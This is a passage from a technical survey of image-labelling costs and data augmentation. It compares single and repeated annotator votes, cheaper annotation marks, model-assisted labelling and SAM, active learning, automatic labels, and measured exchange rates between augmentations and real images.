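A project that can pay for 30,000 votes can label 30,000 images once each, or label 10,000 images three times each and take the majority. If there are two categories and mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, where η is the chance that one vote is wrong. The formula above then gives the number of correctly labelled images each dataset is equivalent to.

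| Votes that are wrong | Majority labels that are wrong | Value of 30,000 images, one vote each | Value of 10,000 images, three votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 19,200 | 8,900 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 10,800 | 6,300 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 1,200 | 880 |

Labelling each example once gives the best result in every row of the table. Majority voting makes the labels cleaner, but it discards information because a 2–1 result counts the same as a 3–0 result.

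The calculation leaves out the cost of finding images. If 10% of votes are wrong, buying three votes per image is better value than buying one when finding an image costs more than about four votes. If 20% are wrong, the threshold falls to about 1.7 votes. Paying for repeated readings may therefore make sense for a team with a limited supply of medical scans, but usually not for a team that downloads photographs from the web.

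Experiments mostly agree with the calculation. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) proved that, with two categories, it is best to label each example once if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. Their method trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, and trains again with more weight on reliable workers. With 1.2 million simulated votes on ImageNet, and with 35,000 real votes collected for COCO, the method did best with one vote per image.

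When most workers are unreliable, ordinary methods can benefit from more votes per image. Khetan and colleagues simulated workers labelling CIFAR-10, of whom only about a fifth were reliable and the rest chose labels at random. A standard method that judges workers by comparing their votes improved when the number of votes per image rose from one to five, because with one vote it has nothing to compare. It still did worse than Khetan and colleagues' new method did with one vote per image.

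*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) is the most direct test of collecting three votes per example instead of one, though it used text rather than images. It compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times, for three models and four tasks. The larger set gave better results every time, though often by only one or two points. The paper also tested a compromise in which 10,000 examples were labelled once, and the 1,000 that the trained model flagged as most suspicious received two more votes each. On average, this did slightly better than labelling everything once at recognising offensive language (81.6 against 81.5) and at judging whether one sentence follows from another (59.1 against 58.7).

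A team can also let the number of votes depend on how much the first few agree, as ImageNet's builders did. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) reports that, in simulations, a method of this kind labelled about 50% more examples for the same money.

There is some evidence for paying more per label. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 with weak ones at 10 cents on text tasks. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only accurate ones worked best above $1,024. Once a model has enough examples, extra ones add little and the remaining mistakes matter more. For bounding boxes, where people often disagree, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) also favours repeated labels.

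Extra votes correct few of the mistakes that workers share, such as calling a polecat a ferret. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that one expert label beats the average of ten crowd labels on such fine distinctions. Before choosing between more images and more votes per image, a project can have an expert check a few hundred labels. If the mistakes follow a pattern, clearer definitions or better-informed annotators will probably help more than either.

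Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, even for test sets, it is best to collect one label each for more examples if the only aim is to find the better of two classifiers that sort items into two categories. But a team that wants to know how large the error is, or whether its curve has flattened, needs accurate labels, because adding test images with the same share of wrong labels does not lower the false floor those labels create in the measured error. Northcutt and colleagues recommend high-quality test labels even when the budget allows only cheaper training labels. A project that buys a million training votes could get five votes on each of 5,000 test images by buying 2.5% more votes.

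## Trials of faster and cheaper labelling

Marking where objects are takes most of the labelling time in a dataset such as COCO, so researchers have tried to speed up that step first. Annotators can make simpler marks, or correct a model's marks instead of drawing their own. The time saved is useful only if a model trained on the resulting labels is still accurate, and not every trial has measured that.

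### Four clicks for a box

Annotators usually draw a bounding box by clicking on its corners. The corners often lie outside the object, so a tight box takes several adjustments. In extreme clicking, the annotator clicks on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points, and software draws the box through them. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports that this took 7 seconds per box on PASCAL VOC instead of 35, and that detectors trained on the new boxes were as accurate as those trained on the original ones.

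The fivefold saving depends partly on counting checking time in the older method's 35 seconds. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which describes a large Google collection, splits those roughly 35 seconds into 25.5 seconds of drawing and 9 seconds of checking. Drawing a box by extreme clicking took 7.4 seconds for that collection, so drawing became about 3.4 times faster. Annotators first had to pass a test of 800 boxes, which would take more than an hour and a half at that speed.

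### Precise outlines against rough ones

An annotator can also mark an object with a rough outline, a scribble or a single point. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) cites studies in which single clicks gave better models than other marks for the same annotation budget. In a later trial on segmentation, single points were usually among the worst choices.

That trial used quotes from ten annotation companies to estimate prices (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *How to Efficiently Annotate Images for Best-Performing Deep Learning-Based Segmentation Models*).

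| Mark | Price relative to a precise outline | Number for the price of 1,000 precise outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Precise outline | 100% | 1,000 |
| Rough outline | 30% | 3,300 |
| Bounding box | 8.5% | 11,800 |
| Scribble | 6.1% | 16,300 |
| Single point | 5.6% | 17,900 |

The quotes varied widely. A rough polygon cost 16% of the precise price at one company and 70% at another.

Because a box or a point does not show which pixels belong to the object, the researchers tried several ways of inferring them, including SAM, the model released with *Segment Anything* (2023), which predicts an outline from a box or a few points. They then trained segmentation models on as many labels as each budget allowed.

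Precise outlines almost never gave the best results for the money. On everyday objects from VOC, boxes that SAM had turned into outlines did best, followed by rough outlines. Single points did worst because SAM often outlined only part of the object. A click on a car window, for example, could produce an outline of just the window. Using several points along a scribble largely solved this problem, and also gave the best results on pictures of rivers and other water, which have irregular shapes.

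Medical scans gave different results. For livers on CT scans, rough outlines gave the best results for the labelling effort, and scribbles and points did worse than boxes. For brain tumours on MRI scans, boxes did well again, and rough outlines eventually matched precise ones.

Rough outlines did well because the extra images were worth more than the lost precision. On VOC, halving the error in the outlines helped only slightly compared with doubling the number of images. On the brain scans, accuracy did not change significantly as the outlines' overlap with the precise ones rose from 81% to 93%. (Overlap here means the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover.)

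The advantage lasts only while a team has more images to label. A hospital with just 200 scans cannot spend the savings on labelling more, so it has more reason to pay for precision. The trial may also overstate how well cheap marks work, because software made them from existing precise outlines, whereas a real annotator might mistake swelling for tumour on every scan.

### A person corrects the model's proposal

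In model-assisted labelling, a model proposes labels for new images, people correct them, and the team retrains the model on the corrected labels. Its next proposals should then need fewer corrections.

Andriluka and colleagues tested the correction step. Their software shows the annotator a complete proposed labelling of the image, selected from about 1,000 overlapping regions. The annotator can remove or rename a region, or click on a missed object and choose from other regions the model found there. Two experts took 175 seconds per image with this method and 507 when drawing outlines by hand. The labels from the faster method matched COCO's original labels on 69% of pixels, and the hand-drawn labels matched them on 65%, so there was no sign of a loss in quality.

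The test covered only 20 images, and the model had trained on COCO, so it suited these photographs. Annotators spent 66% of their time between actions, looking at the image and deciding what to do next, so each image would still take nearly two minutes even if every edit were instant.

### 76 masks for the cost of drawing one

A single answer can also label many objects. In an MIT project, Papadopoulos, Weber and Torralba trained a model on 1,000 hand-labelled images and used it to produce more than 10 million segmentation masks, which mark every pixel of an object, on a million unlabelled photographs (*Scaling up instance annotation via label propagation*, 2021).

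Software then arranged the masks of each category in a tree of groups, so that, for example, similar chairs with masks of similar quality ended up together. For each promising group, crowd workers judged 15 masks chosen at random. The team accepted the whole group if at least 85% of those masks were right and rejected it if at most 15% were. Otherwise it split the group in two and repeated the process.

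The project accepted 993,677 masks based on about 192,000 yes-or-no answers, which took 1.4 seconds each. The checking took 73 hours and labelling images by hand took about 217, for a total of 290. Drawing a million masks by hand at 80 seconds each would have taken about 22,000 hours, or 76 times as long.

The method saves more time on larger image collections, because the hand-labelled set takes as long to make for a small collection as for a large one. In simulations with 312 hours of work, it produced about 6 times as many masks as hand drawing on 121,000 COCO images, and 19 times as many on 316,000 images from Open Images.

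The accepted masks overlapped an expert's outlines by 81.4% on average, which is close to the figures for hand-drawn datasets. But they covered only 9.7% of the objects in the photographs, probably the ones the model already outlined well. Also, with only fifteen checks per group, a group in which a quarter of the masks are wrong has a 24% chance of passing, and all its mistakes then enter the dataset.

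Papadopoulos and colleagues also compared the two methods over equal working time. The starting model scored 8.1 out of 100 on a segmentation test. Another 73 hours of hand drawing raised the score to 9.6, while 73 hours of checking raised it to 12.7, about three times the gain. But checking supplied about 300 times as many masks, so each checked mask added only about 1% as much as a hand-drawn one.

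### From Segment Anything to SAM 3

Meta went through the full cycle, with repeated retraining, for three models. SAM outlines an object that the user points to, and SAM 2 (2024) extends this to video. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) finds every object that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat".

| Project and stage | Annotators' time | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *Segment Anything*, first stage | 34 seconds per mask, falling to 14 | Clicked on objects and corrected the outlines |
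| *Segment Anything*, second stage | 34 seconds per mask | Labelled objects the model had missed |
| *Segment Anything*, third stage | None | Corrected a sample of 500 images afterwards |
| *SAM 2*, first stage | 37.8 seconds per video frame | Outlined the object in every frame with SAM |
| *SAM 2*, second stage | 7.4 seconds per frame | Outlined it once, then redrew it where tracking failed |
| *SAM 2*, third stage | 4.5 seconds per frame | Corrected the tracking with clicks |
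| Carion and colleagues, by hand | 90 seconds per image and phrase | Drew every mask |
| Carion and colleagues, human checkers | 50 seconds | Checked and corrected the model's masks |
| Carion and colleagues, AI checkers | 23 seconds | Corrected the cases that failed the check |

The 14 seconds for SAM are not directly comparable with the times for COCO, because annotators did not have to name the objects and the team encouraged them to move on to the next image once a mask took more than 30 seconds. With the model masking the easier objects in the second stage, the average time went back up to 34 seconds.

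At these speeds, the 10.2 million masks from the first two stages took between 72,000 and 96,000 hours, about as much work as the whole of COCO. The third stage then produced 1.1 billion masks automatically. To test their quality, professional annotators corrected about 50,000 of them, and 94% of the corrected masks overlapped the originals by more than 90%. But the annotators started from the model's outlines and used the model to make corrections, so they may have left some small mistakes uncorrected.

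For SAM 2, a separate group of people checked every object's outline, or mask, through the whole video and sent bad ones back. In a controlled comparison, 89% of the masks from the fastest method overlapped those from the slowest by more than 75%, but for small objects only 73% did.

About 86% of the time that Carion and colleagues saved over labelling by hand came from confirming that something was absent. About 88.5% of the phrases named things that were not in the image, because such examples teach the model to avoid false detections. Annotators working by hand spent 71 seconds on each of these phrases. Having people check and correct the model's masks instead cut this to 30 seconds, and adding AI checkers cut it to 6. The time for objects that were present fell much less, from 236 seconds by hand to 207 with human checkers and 152 with AI checkers. A project that labels only what is in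 its images would therefore be about 1.6 times as fast as working by hand, compared with four times for the full set of phrases.

Showing annotators the model's masks without changing anything else saved almost no time (86 seconds instead of 90). On video, checking and correcting proposals took 40% longer than labelling from scratch, although annotators found 9% more objects.

*SurgSLOT* (2025) reports a larger speedup on surgical video, from 3 masks a minute by hand to 26 with a model. People label a few frames, the model extends the masks to the others, and annotators correct the results before a senior surgeon reviews them.

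### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the most useful images. A team trains a model on a small labelled set, has people label the images for which the model's predictions are least certain, and retrains the model.

Choosing which items to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose each item is a number between 0 and 1, and every item above some unknown boundary belongs to one class. Finding the boundary to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels if the items are chosen at random. If each label is instead requested for the midpoint of the range that could still contain the boundary, it halves that range, so ten labels are enough.

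The same case shows how active learning can fail. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 35%, and one early mistake directs the later questions to the wrong place. The method also assumes a single boundary. If some items near 0 also belonged to the upper class, the method might never select them for labelling, because its predictions there would already be confident.

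The data-pruning experiments give indirect evidence for photographs. Sorscher and colleagues found that hard examples were the better choice only when data was plentiful, and most pruning methods did worse than random selection when they kept a small share of the data. Active learning starts with few labels, so random or typical images are probably safer in the first rounds.

Uncertain images may also take longer to label. In Segment Anything, the objects left for the second stage took 34 seconds each, compared with an average of 14 at the end of the first. If active learning chose equally difficult objects, it would cut labelling costs only if it reached the same accuracy with less than 41% as many labels. A team can test whether it does by spending the same amount of money on labelling a random batch and an uncertain batch, then training a model on each.

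A related approach uses a model to decide how many votes each image needs. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, combined workers' votes with a classifier's predictions and stopped asking about an image once the estimated risk of a wrong label was low enough. On 125,689 ImageNet photographs in 100 categories, 80% of the labels were right after an average of 0.35 votes per image. The same method without a classifier needed 6.7 times as many votes. The method chose at random among the unfinished images, so this saving did not come from asking about the most uncertain ones first.

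A fifth of those labels were still wrong, and 0.98 votes per image raised accuracy only to 87%. Most of the tests also used simulated workers. Liao and colleagues modelled these workers on the mistakes of 67 real people, after finding that simulating purely random mistakes gave results that were too optimistic.

### Training on a model's own answers

Pseudo-labels are a model's own predictions, used as if they were correct labels. The team trains a model on the labelled images, applies it to the unlabelled ones, keeps the most confident predictions as labels, and trains again on the original and newly labelled images.

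In tests by Liao and colleagues, pseudo-labels reduced the number of votes needed on every group of categories, especially groups of similar categories such as dog breeds. But the model's mistakes could also become training data and make it more likely to repeat them, so the researchers had to change the method to prevent this feedback loop.

Confidence alone can be a poor way to choose pseudo-labels. In a simulation by Papadopoulos and colleagues, group checking produced 15,628 masks with an average overlap of 83%. Selecting masks by the model's confidence matched that average only for the top 67. The 15,628 most confident masks had an average overlap of 66%.

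Carion and colleagues tested how much checking labels improves accuracy. They left food and drink out of the training of SAM 3 and its AI checkers, then used these models to label pictures of food and drink. Training on the unchecked masks helped a little. Masks filtered by the AI checkers helped much more and, in large enough numbers, gave about the same accuracy as masks that people had checked and corrected. This worked well only when half of the training data was high-quality data on other subjects. Without that data, accuracy was lower for all three kinds of masks, and the gap between AI-checked and human-checked masks grew.

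### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from image-text pairs, can look for objects that a user names. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) used such models to draw boxes in four existing datasets. They trained small detectors from scratch on either these boxes or the original human ones. The researchers work at Voxel51, a company that makes software for image datasets and so has an interest in the result.

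The table shows the results for one labelling model, YOLO-World, with scores out of 100.

| Dataset | Estimated cost of human boxes | Cost of automatic boxes | Score with human boxes | Score with automatic boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 20 everyday categories | $1,442 | $0.05 | 75.6 | 71.5 |
| COCO, 80 everyday categories | $30,598 | $0.42 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| LVIS, 1,203 categories | $45,725 | $0.42 | 8.7 | 5.9 |
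| BDD, street scenes | $46,327 | $0.29 | 43.4 | 27.1 |

Automatic labelling cost $1.18 in total, compared with an estimated $124,092 for human labelling. The estimate assumes 3.6 cents per box and is not what the datasets actually cost. The $1.18 covers only the rental of a graphics processor and excludes the human labels used to train YOLO-World.

The automatic labels reduced accuracy only slightly on common objects but much more on street scenes. The detector trained on them scored zero for the categories "rider" and "motor", while the one trained on human labels scored 31 and 32. Griffin and colleagues suggest that clearer descriptions of such categories might help. They also note that a larger detector trained on automatic labels beat a smaller one trained on human labels on VOC and COCO. But the larger detector did even better with human labels, so this does not show that the two kinds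 of label are equally good.

Keeping only the most confident boxes made the trained detectors worse. On VOC, raising YOLO-World's confidence threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of boxes that were correct from about 60% to 94%. But the share of objects with a correct box fell from 89% to 56%, and the trained detector's score fell from 71.5 to 61.2. Detection training usually treats an object without a box as background, so a missing box teaches the detector to ignore the object. The researchers used human labels to find the best threshold, and a team without any would have to guess.

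A team may not need to train its own detector. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) examines when better accuracy justifies the cost of labels, given that some commercial vision-language models cost as little as $0.00025 per image. At that price, the estimated cost of drawing COCO's bounding boxes would cover processing about 122 million images. This comparison excludes the cost of training and running a detector, and any difference in accuracy.

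Some projects also replace the human checkers with models. In *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026), one model writes descriptions of objects, others find and outline them, and models then check the results and remove bad examples. If a checking model is prone to the same mistakes as the models that made the labels, it will miss those mistakes.

### The work that still needs people

People have to define the categories before a model can apply them. Carion and colleagues give the example of "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. For their main test set, they collected labels from three people for each image-phrase pair and gave a model credit for matching any of the three.

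Rare and specialised objects also still need human labels. SAM 3 has difficulty with aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images without extra training, though a few human labels can help a lot. The AI checkers learned from people's decisions to accept or reject masks, and the checker that looked for missed objects needed some more human labels in new subject areas.

For medical images, an expert may have to decide the correct label. A model can quickly trace the edge of a suspected tumour, but someone still has to judge whether it is a tumour.

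Test labels most need to be independent of the model, because a model will score too well on labels it helped to make. The SAM 2 team therefore labelled its test videos with the slowest method. If the 571 tracked objects in its two public evaluation sets appeared in videos of average length, this took about 500 hours, when the fastest method would have taken about 60. The labels were still not fully independent, because annotators drew them with help from the original SAM.

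## Experiments on how many real images an augmentation is worth

A team can also train on altered copies of images it has already labelled, which is called data augmentation. The copies need no new labels, because a mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The software usually makes a new random copy each time it feeds an image to the network, so the copies take up no storage. Researchers have measured how many extra real images would improve a model as much as augmentation does.

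### The main augmentations and why they may help

A horizontal flip mirrors the image. A random crop keeps only part of it, sometimes less than a tenth, and enlarges that part to the usual size. Colour changes alter the brightness, contrast or hue. If the label is a bounding box or an outline, the software has to move it along with the pixels.

Random mixtures draw on a longer list of changes. TrivialAug, for example, picks from 14 common changes to an image's colours and geometry, and engineers often add flips and crops to these.

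Blends combine two images. Mixup averages them pixel by pixel and mixes their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels according to the share of the area each image fills.

Augmentation may help simply because the network sees more varied examples. It may also teach the network invariance, which means giving the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes, such as which way a dog is facing. Augmentation also makes training noisier. Training adjusts the network after each small batch of images, and randomly altered copies make these adjustments vary more, which may steer the network away from solutions that suit only the training images.

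### From two error curves to an exchange rate

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, turned the gain from augmentation into a number of images. They fitted one power law with a floor to networks trained with an augmentation and another to plain networks trained without it. For a given number of images n, they took the augmented network's result and worked out how many images a plain network would need to match it. The difference between that number and n is the exchange rate. They used accuracy, but the same calculation in terms of error is

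extra images = ((E − c) / a)^(−1/b) − n

where E is the error with augmentation at n images, and a, b and c are the constants of the plain curve.

Suppose the curves are

plain: error = 0.05 + 30 × n^(−0.5)

flips: error = 0.055 + 24 × n^(−0.5)

strong mixture: error = 0.08 + 14 × n^(−0.5)

With 40,000 images, the strong mixture gives an error of 0.08 + 14/200, or 15%. The plain network reaches 15% when 30/√n is 0.10, at 90,000 images. The mixture is therefore worth 50,000 extra images.

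| Real images | Extra images that flips are worth | Extra images that the strong mixture is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 21,000 |
| 40,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 |
| 160,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| 360,000 | 84,000 | −44,000 |

In this example, the strong mixture helps most at first, but its higher error floor makes it harmful once the team has enough real images. If an augmentation brought the error below the plain network's floor of 5%, the formula would have no solution, because no number of real images would bring the plain network's error that low.

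### What the measurements found

Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in the same ten categories as CIFAR-10. After removing duplicates, they had 193,523 training images. They trained ResNets on subsets of different sizes, giving each network the same number of training steps, and repeated each main experiment at least five times.

According to the fitted curves, TrivialAug with flips and crops was worth about 100,000 extra images at a training set size of 50,000. This was the highest peak of any augmentation shown, but its value also declined soonest. Horizontal flips were worth less but would still help at 350,000 images. This is a forecast, since the training set had fewer than 200,000 images.

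The paper also reports that a plain network would need 1.88 times as many images to match one trained on 48,000 images with flips, so flips were worth about 42,000 extra images. At 19 cents per label, the price Han and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, that would save about $8,000. For TrivialAug with flips and crops, the multiple was about 4, or 144,000 extra images. This is well above the 100,000 from the fitted curves, so the estimate depends considerably on how researchers read the plain network's curve. Some augmentations did harm, with multiples of 0.93 for random colour changes and 0.76 for blurring.

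Larger networks gained more from augmentation. The same strong mixture had a multiple of about 4 for the main network, which had 11 million parameters, but only 2.5 for a ResNet with 78,000.

These rates compare training with augmentation to training without it. Most engineers already use some augmentation, and adding flips to a network that already trains on flipped images would not bring the full gain again.

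### Varied copies and realistic copies

To see why the strong mixture loses its value, Geiping and colleagues replaced each of 48,000 images with a fixed number of altered copies. The table gives the multiple for each number of copies.

| Copies of each image | Flips and crops | TrivialAug with flips and crops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 2.94 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 3.72 | 2.86 |
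| 16 | about 4 | 3.71 |

A single flipped and cropped copy was as useful as the original, so these copies are consistent with real photographs. Replacing each image with one strongly altered copy had the same effect as losing 30% of the dataset. The strong mixture of alterations makes up for this by producing copies that differ more from one another. This variety helps when a team has few images. With many real images, the network already sees plenty of variety, but the altered copies still look unlike the test photographs.

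The table also shows that each further copy adds less. Two flipped and cropped copies of an image were worth almost two real images, but sixteen were worth only about four.

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, found much the same on CIFAR-10. They kept the training set at 50,000 images but varied the split between separate photographs and altered copies. When at least half were separate photographs, an altered copy helped almost as much as a new photograph. A team with 25,000 photographs could therefore get most of the benefit of buying 25,000 more by adding one altered copy of each. The test doesn't show that another 25,000 copies would be as useful.

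An earlier experiment suggested that a warped copy is worth at most one real image. In *Understanding data augmentation for classification*, Wong, Gatt and colleagues (2016) started with 500 handwritten digits per category and added warped copies until they had up to 5,000. The warped digits never gave better results than the same number of real ones. This limit applies to each copy, so it does not contradict a multiple of 4, which comes from showing the network many different copies of each image. The limit also assumes that the test images resemble the training images.

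### When the test images are different

Augmentation can be worth far more real images under distribution shift. Geiping and colleagues took the networks trained on CINIC-10 and tested them on two other datasets. CIFAR-10 differs slightly from CINIC-10 because its makers processed the images differently. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise and other damage.

| Augmentation of 48,000 images | Multiple on CINIC-10 | Multiple on CIFAR-10 | Multiple on CIFAR-10-C |
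|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | no number is enough |
| TrivialAug with flips and crops | about 4 | 7.6 (extrapolated) | no number is enough |

More CINIC-10 photographs do little to prepare a network for damaged images, so the error curve without augmentation levels off at a high error. The strong mixture of augmentations distorts colours and shapes, which helps the network cope with damage. With more than about 3,000 training images, the network trained on this mixture had an error below the level at which the plain curve flattens. There was then no exchange rate, because no number of extra photographs on the plain curve would give an error that low.

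The claim that no number of photographs would be enough depends on the fitted floor, which is uncertain. It also applies only to photographs from the same source, so real blurred photographs from elsewhere might help a great deal.

An augmentation that helps on ordinary images can also hurt on corrupted ones. Training on 48,000 images with flips and crops gave no better results on CIFAR-10-C than training on 12,000 without them.

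The largest reduction in training data comes from a different task, optical flow, in which a network estimates how far each pixel moves between two video frames. In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) trained a network on computer-made scenes of shapes moving over photographs and tested it on scenes from an animated film. Augmenting the training scenes by changing their colours and geometry cut the average error from 7.66 to 4.60 pixels. With augmentation, a network trained on about a hundredth of the data did better than one trained on 2.4 million scenes without augmentation.

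This factor of 100 cannot be compared with the multiples for CINIC-10, because the film looked different from the training scenes. Augmentation added colour changes between the two frames. The original scenes never contained such changes, so more of those scenes could not have taught the network to handle them. Mayer and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for object recognition.

They also found that imitating the camera's flaws helps. When they gave computer-made training images the colour errors of a real camera sensor, a network that estimates depth from two views improved by 5% on real street scenes.

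### Tests of invariance and noise

Geiping and colleagues tested whether augmentation helps only by teaching invariance, by building networks that always give an image and its mirror image the same answer. These networks beat ordinary networks trained without flips. With small and medium training sets, they did worse than an ordinary network trained on random flips, but they caught up as the training set grew.

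In another test, the researchers made a dataset by rotating ten photographs, one from each of ten categories. Training with flips and crops helped the network recognise new rotations, even though the test contained no flipped or cropped views, which rotation cannot produce.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a study of molecules, networks with the right symmetries built in outperformed networks trained with augmentation, and their lead grew with computing power. This may be because the forces in a molecule follow these symmetries exactly, while photographs follow theirs only roughly. Augmentation still helped networks without built-in symmetry. When they made 100 passes over 1% of the data, their progress eventually fell behind the power law seen with fresh data, and augmentation restored that power law.

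There is also evidence that augmentation helps partly by making training noisier. Geiping and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the adjustments to the network's parameters varied more between batches with random flips and crops (24.7) than without augmentation (13.2). The noisier training also led to flatter solutions, in which small changes to the parameters do less harm. Researchers associate flatness with lower error on new images. When the team instead made four fixed copies of each image and always showed them together, the variation fell to 10.3 and the solution was less flat than with no augmentation, so the randomness mattered as well as the extra copies. But flatness can't explain everything, because networks trained with TrivialAug had fairly flat solutions at every dataset size, including sizes where TrivialAug's value had fallen.

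Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar suggest that augmentation also changes which features a network learns first. They give the example of a network that recognises cows by the grass around them. To test the idea, they added a row of random pixels to photographs as a false cue, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. Moving the row up or down by at most two pixels during training improved accuracy on clean test images, even when the row never left its half of the picture. Augmentation can therefore weaken a false cue without removing it, provided that it alters the cue.

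### Larger datasets and longer training

Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues measured the effect on vision transformers in *How to train your ViT?* (2021). They combined random mixtures and Mixup with regularization that switches off random parts of the network during training. Their best networks trained on the 1.3 million competition images scored about as well as plain ones trained on the full ImageNet, which is ten times larger. Both used roughly the same amount of computation, with 300 passes over the small set and 30 over the large one.

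This tenfold saving reflects regularization as well as augmentation. Most of the extra images in the full ImageNet show categories outside the competition's 1,000, so each one probably helps less than another image from those 1,000 would. The saving did not extend to the largest network. With the best settings for each dataset, a network with 86 million parameters scored 79.8% on ImageNet after training on the small set and 80.4% after training on the large one. The largest network, with 307 million parameters, scored 75.7% and 82.1%.

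Augmentation also needs enough training time to be useful. With 30 passes over the full ImageNet, augmentation and regularization hurt all but the largest networks. With 300 passes, they helped more networks but still hurt the smaller ones. After 300 passes, the best network with 86 million parameters scored 85.5%, compared with 84.2% for an earlier network of the same size trained on JFT-300M, which has about 25 times as many images.

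Steiner and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on 19 different tasks. Networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet did significantly better than those pre-trained on the competition images, even with equal computation. The difference was much less clear on ImageNet itself. When two models score about the same, Steiner and colleagues recommend choosing the one trained on more data over the one trained with more augmentation.

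Newer studies mostly report gains in accuracy rather than how many real images an augmentation is worth, but they also find that augmentation matters most when data are scarce. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), the gap between self-supervised networks trained with and without hand-designed augmentations almost disappeared as the dataset grew. *Equally Critical* (2025) examines networks that learn from another network's outputs. In one set-up, crops and blends helped most when there were few images per category, while all augmentations led to about the same accuracy when there were many.

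*PhaseCLIP* (2026) reports that augmentation usually helped most on satellite images when there were one to four labelled images per category. The exception was the hardest dataset, which also had the most categories. Augmentation still added 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points there with 16 or 32 images per category. How much data is enough therefore depends on the task.

Augmentation saves on labelling but takes more computing. *Ctrl-A* (2026) found that with strong augmentation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose significantly between 200 and 350 passes, and slightly from 350 to 500. *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026) adds that augmentations with more possible results, such as rotation by any angle, are likely to need longer training than flips. It concludes that neither more images nor more augmentations are always better.

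A team can reduce this cost by augmenting only some images. In *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling*, Kuchnik and Smith (2018) chose images that an initial model predicted poorly or that strongly influenced it. On NORB, a set of toy photographs, adding shifted copies of the best selection of 10% of the images raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.8%, about the same as adding shifted copies of all of them. A random 10% raised it to 88.3%. They trained only a final classifier on a frozen network, so the saving may be different when the whole network is trained.

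### Categories that get worse

An augmentation can raise average accuracy but lower it for some categories. Earlier studies found that strong random crops lowered accuracy by as much as 20% for individual ImageNet categories. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can happen. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network then learns to label wheels as cars, and accuracy on the "wheel" category falls.

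Much of the apparent harm came from ImageNet's labels, because the crops had mostly changed which of several plausible names the network predicted. For the 50 categories that lost the most accuracy, the strongest crops lowered the average by 5% on the original labels but by only 1% on the corrected labels of Beyer and colleagues, which allow several right answers. For "barn spider", accuracy on the original labels fell from 63% to 47%, yet the strongest crops gave the best result on the corrected ones.

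Some of the harm was real, since 37 categories still lost more than 4% on the corrected labels. An earlier fix, which turned off augmentation for the categories that got worse, failed. In the car example, the bad crops come from photographs of cars, so weakening the crops for "wheel" changes nothing. Kirichenko and colleagues instead adjusted the crops for categories the network had begun to predict too often, and accuracy on the affected categories rose by 2.5%.

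*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that blending two images, like cropping, helps some categories more than others. Scoring each category separately, with and without the augmentation, would reveal which ones it harms.

### Changes to the true label, and what copies cannot add

An altered image keeps its original label, which can then be wrong. A mirrored "b", for example, looks like a "d". When Geiping and colleagues used random flips on 48,000 handwritten letters, the multiple was 0.16, so a network trained without augmentation needed only about 7,700 letters to do as well. For handwritten digits, the multiple was 0.4. Wong and colleagues found that shifting a digit's pixels by eight pixels or more could make it unreadable even to people.

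Medical images need particular care. If a doctor judges a skin lesion partly by its colour, recolouring the photograph may remove the evidence for the diagnosis or make a harmless lesion look dangerous. Because the label would stay the same, the network would learn to ignore a useful sign. Someone who knows the subject should check a sample of altered images before training starts.

Even a safe augmentation can only rework what is already in the images. Mayer and colleagues point out that theirs could not create new textures or change how objects in a group were arranged. Flipping and cropping ten photographs of a worm snake produces more views of those photographs, but it does not show another snake or one in a different position. It also cannot supply a missing category, or the streets of a city that nobody has photographed.

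## Experiments with generated images in place of real ones

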